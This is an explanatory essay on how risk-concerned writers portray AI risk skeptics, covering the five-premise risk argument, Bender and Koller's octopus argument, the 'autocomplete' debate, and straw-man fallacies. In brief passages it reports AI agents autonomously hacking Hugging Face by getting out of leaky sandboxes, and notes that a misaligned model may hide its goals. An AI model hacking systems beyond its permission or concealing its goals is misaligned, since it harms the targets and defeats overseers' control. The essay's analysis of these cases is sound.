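# Portraying AI risk skeptics as denying that AI capabilities are advancing

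## What AI risk skeptics can reject without denying progress

Researchers, company heads and journalists disagree about whether artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A risk-concerned writer argues in public that advanced AI may well cause one. An AI risk skeptic thinks such a catastrophe is very unlikely, or not worth the attention it gets. Much of the disagreement is about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train an LLM to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

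Some writers concerned about AI risk portray skeptics as believing that an LLM is mere autocomplete, a program that produces likely next words without real understanding or intelligence. In this portrayal, skeptics also believe that AI systems are not really improving, so they see nothing to fear from them.

Here, "the autocomplete view" means the belief about next words, and "capability denial" means the belief that AI's abilities are unreal or have stopped improving. A person can hold either without the other. A writer who attributes capability denial to someone with a different view is attacking a straw man. The target is a weak man if only the weakest advocates of skepticism hold that belief, and a hollow man if no identifiable person does.

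The charge of denying progress is damaging in late 2026, because anyone who still calls AI systems fakes looks badly out of date. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known skeptics, said in Seoul in October that current AI only replays knowledge humanity has already built up, but he made an exception for mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, compared the view that AI is just autocomplete to the way conservatives used to dismiss climate change.

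### The argument in five premises

Risk-concerned writers have put the case for existential risk in many forms. Five premises are enough to place most of the people who reject it:

1. *Arrival.* AI will reach human level, matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and then pass it.
2. *Timing.* This will happen soon enough to matter now.
3. *Goals.* Such systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend.
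4. *Control.* People may be unable to control or stop them.
5. *Correction.* Society will not correct the problem in time.

A well-known longer version is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at the funder Open Philanthropy. Its first premise covers both whether and when the relevant AI will arrive. It is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems that make plans, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion. This standard is narrower than human-level AI, since a system could meet it and be poor at much else, but also higher, since the comparison is with the best humans. The next premises are that developers will have strong incentives to build such systems, that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe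 ones that still look attractive to deploy, and that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, doing perhaps a trillion dollars of damage. The last two are that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

Each of Carlsmith's premises is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole argument is the product of its steps. Carlsmith arrived at roughly 5 percent by 2070, and raised the figure to more than 10 percent a year later. The same arithmetic works for five premises, and it explains how two skeptics can agree on the risk while agreeing about little else. Suppose that Ada, who is invented, gives arrival 95 percent, timing 90, goals 50, control 2 and correction 50, each on the assumption that the earlier premises hold:

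0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.02 × 0.50 ≈ 0.004

Ada puts the chance of catastrophe at about 0.4 percent. Ben, also invented, thinks AI is a parlor trick and gives superhuman AI a 0.5 percent chance of arriving. He grants that such a machine would be terrifying and gives each of the other four premises 90 percent, which puts his chance of catastrophe at about 0.3 percent. Both are AI risk skeptics, but only Ben resembles the portrayal of skeptics as denying that AI capabilities are advancing.

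Rejecting a single premise is therefore enough, provided the rejection is firm. If Ada raised her probability that people will lose control from 2 percent to 30, she would still be fairly confident that they will keep it, but her total would rise to about 6 percent and she would no longer be much of a skeptic. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) make this point against optimists in *AI Survival Stories*. They reduce the argument to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then discuss four ways humanity might survive. The science may prove too hard, governments may ban the research, the systems' goals may turn out to be compatible with human survival, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough, but they argue that to rule out significant risk, an optimist has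 to be unreasonably confident that at least one will hold.

Of those four, only the first is a claim about what AI will be able to do, and it is a very strong one. Cappelen and colleagues consider a span of thousands of years, so "the science is too hard" has to mean too hard for millennia. They mention the objection that scaling up LLMs will not produce general intelligence, and say it may be more relevant to the next few decades. In the five-premise version, that objection belongs under timing, which, like arrival, is a premise about capabilities. The other three premises, goals, control and correction, are about what happens once those capabilities exist.

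People who aren't skeptics also draw this distinction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks down the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a treaty against superintelligence. It lists separately the claims that such a system would be unaligned with human survival and that it would overpower human oversight. The book gives much less argument for two further claims, that a treaty is the best remedy and that states must enact it now. A reader could accept every technical step and still reject those two. An undated forum post, *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, likewise sorts skeptics by the one point at which each departs from the usual argument, taking the rest as given.

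### Rejecting the later premises

LeCun's reaction to the Hugging Face hack is an example of a skeptic disagreeing only about controllability, meaning whether people can keep an AI system within the goals and limits they set, even when it is very capable. He did not dispute what the agents had done. He told Forlini that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold the agents, were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable".

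In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) restates Carlsmith's premises and notes several ways to resist them. One can doubt that sufficiently powerful systems are feasible by 2070, question what sort of disempowerment would follow, or deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. Thorstad's own objection concerns goals, specifically the step from "power would be useful to an agent" to "the agent will seize it". Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, yet Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The argument for catastrophe needs AI systems so indifferent to such things that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to achieve their goals, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish this.

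Part of that objection depends on AI being capable, so a skeptic who held the autocomplete view could hardly make that part of the case. Thorstad argues that instructions go disastrously wrong when a programmer has to reduce a goal to a crude formula, but that language models show a consistent grasp of morality and are less likely to take a badly worded instruction literally. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model may not do what it says it would do, and Thorstad grants that a system with bad goals may have an incentive to hide them.

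*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs an argument that AI can threaten humanity's existence only where human frailty allows it. On this argument, reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the risk, and society already has other good reasons to reduce them, so there is little need to spend heavily on scenarios of AI takeover. None of these steps assumes that AI is weak. The final inference is doubtful because work done for other reasons may not cover the dangers that matter most in a takeover, and the paper itself presents the inference as open to debate.

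A present-harm critic, someone who objects to damage done by systems already in use, may have no settled opinion on any of the five premises. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, call such people reformers. Reformers want regulators to look first at harms such as racist policing and systems that rate résumés lower when they read as female. That priority makes some of them skeptics under the "not worth the attention" half of the definition, but it doesn't require believing that AI has stalled, since a system that improves can do more damage. Schneier and Sanders side with the reformers. They also cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who rejects the correction premise because he thinks existential dangers would not arrive suddenly and people would have time to change course.

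Capabilities remain part of the dispute after the second premise, though. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast, then compared optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Disagreements over current facts made up 19 percent of the root disagreements, about half of what the number of factual claims would predict. Disagreements over causes and forecasts made up two-thirds. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence uncontrollable in the long run, agreed on the present state of the technology but disagreed on, among other things, whether new capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The pace of progress therefore also matters to the dispute over control and correction. One of the main optimistic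 arguments, used by ten speakers, was a doubt about future capabilities: that no credible near-term path leads to superintelligence.

### Five claims inside "capabilities are advancing"

The portrayal has a second ambiguity. Someone accused of denying that AI capabilities are advancing might be denying any of these:

1. *Present ability.* AI systems can already do difficult and useful things.
2. *Improvement.* They are getting better.
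3. *LLM route.* Larger and better-trained LLMs will lead to human-level AI.
4. *Any route.* Human-level AI will come by some route or other, within some stated time.
5. *Understanding.* The systems understand what they are working on.

Strictly speaking, capability denial means denying that AI is capable now or that it is improving. Those are the two claims that evidence from 2026 can settle most directly. Claims about where LLMs, or any other approach, can lead are forecasts. Whether AI understands depends partly on what the word means, and test results cannot settle some versions of this doubt. If a machine trained only on text cannot understand in principle, no exam score will change that. According to the essay in Transformer, people who repeat the doubt secondhand often miss this and think they are describing measured performance.

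Suppose this time that Ada manages the software at a container port. AI agents now write most of her team's code, and each new release does jobs the last one couldn't, so she affirms the claims about present ability and improvement. She thinks LLMs will stall short of human level because nothing in their training teaches them how a swinging load behaves, and she says they understand her cranes about as well as a tide table understands the sea. She therefore denies the claims about the LLM route and understanding. But she expects a different kind of machine, one that learns from cameras and sensors, to match people within fifteen years, so she affirms the claim about any route. A journalist who quotes only her remark about the tide table can make her sound like Ben.

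Ada's two denials also don't make her a skeptic about risk, because they aren't about goals, control or correction. If she changed her mind about control, she could become a risk-concerned writer without changing any of her opinions about LLMs.

The claims can still support each other. Someone who thinks that planning requires a model of the physical world, and that LLMs have none, has a reason to reject the LLM route, and that reason is close to a doubt about whether LLMs understand. LeCun reasons roughly like this. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he said there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. In a lecture that April, he dismissed the idea that LLMs will get there and said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path (Brown University,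 *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

Three other positions come up as often as his. The linguist Emily Bender is the person most associated with the autocomplete view. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that scaling LLMs will produce general intelligence but still worries about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its largest effects to take decades.

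| Critic | Position in one line | Premises accepted | Premises rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | LLMs learn the form of language and never its meaning | None; the later ones do not come up | Arrival, at least by way of LLMs |
| Gary Marcus | LLMs are the wrong road to human-level AI, and AI is still worrying | Arrival, given a new design; some of the concern about control | Timing, where the forecast rests on LLMs |
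| Yann LeCun | Human-level AI will come by another route, and people will stay in charge | Arrival | Near-term timing, goals, control, correction |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Abilities may rise fast while effects on society come slowly | Arrival in part; goals, at least for the sake of argument | Timing of the effects, control, correction |

The last row fits the grid least well. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, allow that capabilities may keep advancing rapidly, but they call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They therefore reject the part of arrival in which AI passes human level in general. They don't need to dispute the claim about goals because they think people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and that such control is not especially hard. They also tell readers not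 to mistake them for "AI skeptics", by which they mean people who doubt that AI will amount to much, which an AI risk skeptic need not doubt.

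## The claim that language models are mere autocomplete

The autocomplete view started as a fair description of one stage in building an LLM. Whether it fits a finished chatbot depends on what developers do after that stage.

### How developers make a language model

A developer starts with a huge collection of text and a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text.

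Take the words "Three plus five equals". Suppose that early in training the network gives "eight" a probability of 2 percent and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. In the collection, the next word is "eight". The software scores the miss with a number called the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token:

loss = −ln(0.02) ≈ 3.9

It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the network later gives "eight" a probability of 60 percent, the loss on this example drops to about 0.5. After an enormous number of these corrections, the developer has a base model. To generate text with it, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back in and repeats. Neither side disputes that this is autocomplete in the same sense as a phone keyboard suggesting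 the next word.

Base models can be strange to use. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller gave the prompt "Three plus five equals" to GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI had released the year before. Four of its five continuations gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other became a story. For The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper ran GPT-2 on a laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the sentence with an invented president who had resigned "under fire". In the text it learned from, a phrase like that is usually followed by more about the person, not by an answer.

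In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers continue training the model on examples of instructions followed by good responses. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter" to the question, GPT-2 treated the instruction as more text to continue and produced a passage about a Mrs. Taylor and some old documents. A tuned model tries to write the verse. Tuning can use the same arithmetic as the earlier training, raising the probability of the next token, but the examples now show someone doing what someone else asked.

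Reinforcement learning is a bigger change. The model writes whole answers of its own, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or a program that checks the result. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a function that sorts dates, and three pass the tests. The training software then raises the probability of the choices that led to those three. Nobody wrote those three functions beforehand, so at this stage there is no "real next token" for the model to predict.

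"Autocomplete" therefore accurately describes a base model, both in what it learned to do and in how it behaves. A finished chatbot still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but those probabilities are no longer just estimates of how a document would continue. They also reflect which responses people approved of and which ones worked. Much of the disagreement over the word arises because one side focuses on how the model produces text and the other on what its developers trained it to achieve.

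### Learning meaning from form alone

The argument behind the phrase is older than ChatGPT. Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller wrote their paper after a long debate on Twitter in 2018, and it won an award at a leading conference in their field, as *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts. They define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language:

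M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. Understanding an expression means working back from it to the intent. When somebody says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data includes E but not I, so they conclude that it cannot, even in principle, learn the relation between the two, however much text it is trained on.

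They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen either island, but he is very good at finding patterns, and in time he can predict how B will reply to almost anything. He then cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

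Small talk goes well, because it only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!" to messages with similar words, so O sends that, and A accepts it. Finally a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O can't help, because he has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a version of this emergency, and one of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

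The argument has broad exceptions. Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn some meaning if it is trained on text paired with photographs, or on conversations labeled by whether the communication succeeded. They discuss a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They say it could not learn to run programs from code alone, but concede that the collection contains unit tests, short programs that check a piece of code against its expected output. A learner that could use the tests would have "partial grounding", meaning some connection between the symbols and what they are about.

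Bender and Koller did not deny progress either. They wrote in 2020 that their field was in the middle of "rapid hill-climbing" and that LLMs might well become components of a system that understood language, but they questioned whether the field was climbing the right hill. Of the five claims inside "capabilities are advancing", they accepted that models had present abilities and were improving, and denied that models understood language.

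Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) coined the famous phrase "stochastic parrot" a year later in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mainly about the harms of building ever larger models. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities (*stochastic* means governed by chance) and "without any reference to meaning". When the result seems coherent, they argue, the reader has supplied that coherence, because people automatically look for a mind behind fluent text.

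This paper takes its theory of meaning from the earlier one but adds empirical claims. One is that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". Another is that high scores on comprehension tests involve "no actual language understanding", and there were experiments to cite for this second claim. BERT, a Google language model, did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension until researchers added negated versions of the questions, so that certain words no longer hinted at the right answer. Its score then fell to chance. On a different test, BERT relied on whether two sentences shared words, and it scored well below chance once researchers made that shortcut misleading. These results are good reasons to distrust BERT's scores, but we can't infer from them what a differently trained model would do seven years later.

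### From "no understanding" to "limited ability"

Someone who hears that LLMs understand nothing will probably infer that they can't do very much. That follows only if difficult tasks require meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. Their argument that they do is that people constantly think of new things to say, so the octopus in their thought experiment, which has no access to meaning, would have to memorize infinitely many messages and replies.

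A language model that doesn't understand a subject may still do more than memorize it. There are roughly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to store in a table of sums, but the method of carrying digits that children learn in school works for every pair. A model that learns such a method from its training text doesn't need the table, whether or not it understands numbers.

Bender and Koller also argued that the sum GPT-2 had failed was beyond "any pure LM". OpenAI's GPT-3 paper soon contradicted this, reporting in 2020 that the larger model, which had learned only from text prediction, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges makes a similar objection to the catapult example, arguing that some models trained only on text can explain how to build one. Gyges also cites an early GPT-4, reportedly limited to text, that worked out how to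 stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It put the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book and the laptop on top. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-3 result because GPT-4 may already have had some instruction tuning, which would take it outside Bender and Koller's definition of a pure LM.

Bender and Koller's remarks on translation are more telling than any of the failed predictions. Researchers had begun to build translation systems that learned without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller admit that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding, which would avoid the contradiction.

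That reply is consistent, but it can be given for any task. If a model writes a working program, then perhaps writing programs doesn't require understanding either. Used this way, the claim about meaning implies no limit on what a model can do. Gyges calls the definition circular, since meaning is defined as extralinguistic and text is then observed to be linguistic. This is a bit harsh, because a valid argument from a definition can still clear up a confusion. But a person who accepts the argument learns nothing from it about whether an LLM can find a security hole or plan an experiment, and the usual argument for existential risk is about abilities of that kind.

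The argument may also no longer apply to any model in use. Gyges points out that every major model since GPT-4 has learned from images as well as text, and that developers now train models on the results of running code, on automated proof checkers and on human ratings. Several of these are close to Bender and Koller's own examples of grounding. A person who rates a reply records whether it served the intent behind the request, much as in their example of conversations marked for success. Defenders can restrict the argument to systems trained purely on text prediction, but that excludes today's chatbots, and applying it to them goes beyond its premises.

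Gyges goes too far in adding that the 2020 paper, taken literally, implies that modern LLMs do have meaning. The paper says that meaning could "conceivably" be learned from grounded data. If a model is trained on such data, the paper's proof that it cannot learn meaning no longer applies, but whether it understands remains an open question.

### Who holds the view now

The essay in Transformer attributes the autocomplete view to much of the political left. But the view's best-known defenders differ in what they deny, and Bender has changed her position since 2020.

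In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for an Oxford reference work, Bender (2026) calls AI "a parlor trick". She compares it to ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that followed simple rules, turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Even so, its creator's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender grants that today's LLMs are more complex, but says that "at a fundamental level they are also only manipulating linguistic form". She discusses the later training as an example of the hidden human labor in AI products, but it doesn't change her description of what the models do.

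She also puts the word "capabilities" in quotation marks. Developers infer capabilities from scores on finite tests, and she considers that inference unsupported without a theory of how the system gets its answers right. She suggests instead that the model keeps producing likely next words and its testers see "reasoning" in them. The BERT experiments show why someone would worry about this. Still, doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain about seventy years before anyone could explain how, so it is unusually strict to require a theory before accepting that a model has an ability.

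Strictly speaking, this argument disputes the evidence for present ability without denying the ability itself, but in practice the two positions are close. The argument also applies to improvement, since rising scores can't show that ability is growing if a high score isn't evidence of ability. Bender rejects the question of human-level AI because she regards intelligence as an ill-defined concept with roots in race science.

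Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con* (2025) for a general audience. In the jacket copy, the publisher answers "definitely not" to the question of whether computers are about to become better than humans at everything, and calls AI products in medicine, education and other fields "unreliable" and "ineffective". In the book itself, Bender and Hanna describe estimates of the probability of AI doom as "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact".

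A review in The India Forum (2025) agrees with many of their criticisms but faults them for not acknowledging major scientific progress. Its main example is the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, part of which went to researchers who had used AI to predict how proteins fold. Bender effectively answers this in her encyclopedia article, where she describes protein software and chatbots as separate, purpose-built systems that marketing lumps together. That is a fair warning about the term "AI", but the systems are less separate than this suggests, since the protein researchers drew on algorithms from language processing.

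Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic in June 2025 that LLMs "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, and that they are not smart "in any meaningful or recognizably human sense of the word". In the same article, he calls them "impressive probability gadgets", in a passage that jsr6720 quotes in *ai and the man behind the curtain*. Harper is therefore denying that LLMs can understand while conceding that they do something impressive. According to Piper, he has since promoted the article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will transform employment in the short term. His argument doesn't rebut that claim on its own, because whether an employer replaces a translator depends on the quality and price of the translations, and a machine may produce good ones without understanding them.

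The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow does not fully hold the view that language models are mere autocomplete, though he often talks as if he does. Doctorow (2026), in *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"*, mocks the fear that people will teach "the word-guessing program" so many words that it wakes up as a vengeful god. He says that a chatbot can't do your job, although a salesman can convince your boss that it can. But he calls the tools "sometimes useful" and says that programmers who are excited about AI coding tools "have a point". He also thinks AI is very good at some things he wishes nobody did, such as setting a different price for each customer according to what that person will pay. He expects the technology to improve even after the investment bubble bursts, with large gains for anyone who works on optimizing openly available models.

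| Critic | Present ability | Improvement | LLM route | Any route | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Accepted | Accepted | Denied for text alone | Left open | Denied for text alone |
| Bender, in 2026 | Called unsupported | Unsupported, by the same reasoning | Denied | Question rejected | Denied |
| Bender and Hanna | Disputed for many products | Major advances ignored, on The India Forum's reading | Denied | Denied for the near future | Denied |
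| Harper | Partly accepted | Not denied | Denied, if human level requires understanding | Not denied | Denied |
| Doctorow | Accepted for some uses, denied for most jobs | Accepted for open models | Denied | Not denied | Denied by implication |

Capability denial, in the strict sense, describes Bender's recent work best and Harper and Doctorow poorly. It is an even worse description of some other writers who doubt that LLMs understand. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, credits AI with "astounding progress", including gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and argues that seeming to understand language is not the same as understanding it as humans do. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, object to treating models as intelligent agents. They compare them to writing, print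 and internet search, all powerful technologies that let people use what others have learned.

### Piper and the commenters

Responding to Harper, Piper accuses articles like his of "highbrow misinformation". The philosopher Joseph Heath coined the term for claims about climate change that circulate among educated readers and are rarely technically false but consistently mislead. Piper thinks Harper's article is worse, because some of it is wrong. Piper's example is GPT-2, a real next-token predictor that behaves nothing like ChatGPT or Claude, neither of which responds to a question about the president in 1880 by making up the rest of the sentence. Piper concludes that almost all the intelligent behavior people see comes from the work developers do after the prediction stage.

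She adds that a chatbot will, on request, write grammatical English that is as surprising as possible. A model that could only produce the likeliest next word should be unable to do this. Prediction looks to her like something the model can use, even to choose unlikely words, rather than a description of what the model is.

One of Piper's commenters replied that Harper was right, and that LLMs are next-token predictors at every stage of production. The commenter wrote that fine-tuning, which comes after the initial training, only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that nearly all the information in the model was already in the base model. On this account, the rest is a show put on by companies that want customers to feel they are talking to a mind.

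The commenter has a point about the base model. GPT-2 is small and dates from 2019, as Piper acknowledges, so comparing it with Claude changes the model's size as well as its training. A larger base model can do much better. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* itself reproduces a GPT-3 run, from before instruction tuning was standard, in which the model answered questions about a Russian mercenary group fluently and on topic. The 1880 question may therefore exaggerate how much of the ability comes from later training, but it does show that later training determines what a model does with the ability it has.

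"Only shifts the predictions" is a weaker objection than it sounds. For any source of text whatever, the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A base model produces text one token at a time, much as a physicist dictates a proof one word at a time, so this doesn't limit how good the text can be. The quality depends on how well the network can compute the probability of each next token, and training changes that. By shifting those probabilities far enough, developers can get from the wrong answers of 2019 to a program that runs. The commenter correctly describes how the output is produced, but their conclusion about its quality doesn't follow.

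### Alexander's levels

The blogger Scott Alexander noticed that Piper's defense left room to see later training as extra layers on top of a predictor. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) instead argues that the autocomplete view confuses levels of explanation.

Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but that doesn't mean a person doing a sum is thinking about reproduction. Evolution also gave people ways to learn. According to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. A child who predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is" ends up able to add, and when she adds larger numbers, she carries the one rather than guessing what she will see or hear next.

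Alexander applies this to AI. The company that designs the model corresponds to evolution, and next-token prediction corresponds to sensory prediction. Researchers have to examine the finished network to learn what happens inside it, because neither of these settles that. An Anthropic team examined how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally next-token prediction. To do this, Claude has to track how many characters are already on the line. The team found that it represents the count as a position along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the length of the line by an operation that amounts to rotation. Claude learned this method during training because it lowered the loss, without anyone designing it.

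The example also refutes the claim in the Today in Tabs newsletter *A.I. Isn't People* that LLMs aren't black boxes. The newsletter points out that the programmer Andrej Karpathy has written a working LLM in 200 lines of code, and says the big companies' models differ only in "scale and efficiency". Even if that were true, the 200 lines specify how the network learns, not what it has learned, just as a description of evolution doesn't explain how an eye works.

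Alexander's comparison with the brain is the part of his argument a skeptic is most likely to reject. Bender objects to describing brains as computers, which she places in a line of metaphors that includes hydraulic machinery and the piano. She describes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who once tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u", as trying to deflect a criticism by assuming that people work the same way. But most of Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the comparison. It requires only that the goal of a training process can differ from the mechanism the process produces, and the helix is an example of that. The argument doesn't establish that the mechanism amounts to thought. Counting characters is a narrow skill, and someone could accept that a model has an odd internal representation of it while remaining very skeptical that the model understands anything.

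### What the view has to explain in 2026

While writing the article, Piper asked Claude to find a base model that would run on a modest laptop, and had GPT-2 working within five minutes. In another window, Claude was modifying the video game *Pathfinder: Wrath of the Righteous*, to which it had added about three dozen minor characters. When the game crashed, Piper told Claude that a screenshot of the error was on the desktop. Claude found and read it, then fixed the fault, and the game ran. Agents acting on their own also carried out the Hugging Face hack in July.

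Bender's alternative explanation has trouble with cases like these. It works best for conversation, where a charitable reader can find sense in almost anything, as A did with the octopus's remark about the catapult. But a charitable reading can't make a broken game run or get an intruder into a server. Claude passed a modest version of the test that the octopus failed when A needed help with a real problem and a plausible reply was no longer enough.

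A defender can still say, perhaps rightly, that none of this takes understanding, but then a lack of understanding is no longer a reason to expect failure. A defender can also dispute how often the successes happen, as the commenter who defended Harper does. Claude, used through a different coding tool, had added a major feature to the commenter's project, but with bugs so subtle that using it was no better than doing the work by hand. If these tools are so productive, the commenter asked, where is the flood of new software? That is a reasonable question, and one person's game does little to answer it. But researchers can investigate it by counting programs and timing programmers, without first settling what meaning is.

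Rejecting the autocomplete view doesn't commit anyone to a position on catastrophe, as Piper acknowledges. She writes that there are reasons to think AI will never develop the kind of will that could turn against humanity, and reasons to start calling your congressman. Another commenter thanked her for the concession, having recently seen many people argue as if refuting the "stochastic parrot" view proved that superintelligence was five or ten years away.

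## How risk-concerned writers describe skeptics

Piper was answering one named writer, Harper, so anyone can compare Piper's description with what Harper wrote. Other writers describe a whole group, such as the left, the public or "deniers", which makes it much harder to check whether the group holds the views they attribute to it. Philosophers who study argument have identified several ways such a description can mislead, including one in which every quotation is genuine.

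### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

In a textbook straw man, an arguer distorts an opponent's position and then refutes the distortion. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) gives the example of someone who proposes that the American Philosophical Association amend its system of job interviews. An opponent replies that completely abandoning the system would be undesirable, though nobody had suggested abandoning it. In the dispute about AI, it would be a straw man to answer the claim that LLMs will stall short of human level by saying that LLMs are obviously useful.

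Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, identified a second form that doesn't require distorting an opponent's argument. Ribeiro (2008), in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, summarizes it as misrepresenting the state of a whole debate by choosing a relatively weak opponent to criticize. This is now called a weak man, as is picking out the weakest of one opponent's arguments. Aikin and Casey's example is a critic of the local food movement who shows that shorter shipping distances save little fuel and declares the movement "loco". The critic may be right about fuel but hasn't addressed the movement's arguments about farming methods and local economies.

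In 2011, Aikin and Casey added the hollow man, in which an arguer invents a silly position and attributes it to a vaguely defined group, often with the words "some say". Aikin and Casey cite a 2012 column in which Peggy Noonan wrote a crude speech about abortion on behalf of "some left-wing men" without naming any of them.

A weak man is especially hard to detect because the quotations are accurate. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, note that people can detect a misrepresentation only if they know the correct representation. A reader who knows skeptics only through quotations their opponents chose can't tell which skeptics were left out.

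Answering a weak argument can be fair, though. In another of Aikin and Casey's examples, two people are discussing the case against gay marriage, and one brings up a blogger who warned that it would let him marry his box turtle. Nobody claims that this is the best argument on that side, and dismissing it improves the rest of the conversation. Some weak arguments also have many adherents. Aikin and Casey consider the tactic a fallacy when someone uses it to end a discussion too early, or to suggest that the other side isn't competent enough to deserve a hearing. The same quotation from a skeptic can therefore be fair in one article and unfair in another, depending on what the writer infers from it.

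### Why opponents look alike

People may make such mistakes unintentionally because of what psychologists call the outgroup homogeneity effect, the tendency to see members of another group as more alike than members of one's own.

In 1982 Bernadette Park and Myron Rothbart tested this on 90 women at the University of Oregon, about 30 from each of three sororities. Dixon describes the experiment in *Key Study*. The sororities were near one another and had similar values. The women rated how alike the members of each sorority were on ten traits, such as how much they studied, how well they dressed and how much they partied. In all three sororities, members saw their own group as more varied than outsiders saw it.

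Real differences between the sororities can't explain this, because if one had been unusually uniform, both its members and the outsiders should have noticed. All three groups also considered the eight favorable traits more typical of themselves, and two of the three considered the unfavorable traits more typical of the others.

By the time Devos, Comby and Deschamps published their 1996 review, *Asymmetries in Judgements of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability*, more than 40 studies had found a difference in how uniform people consider their own group and other groups. In some of them, people saw their own group as the more uniform one. The most common explanation for seeing other groups as more uniform was familiarity, since people meet more members of their own group, and in more situations. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because men and women show the effect when judging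 each other.

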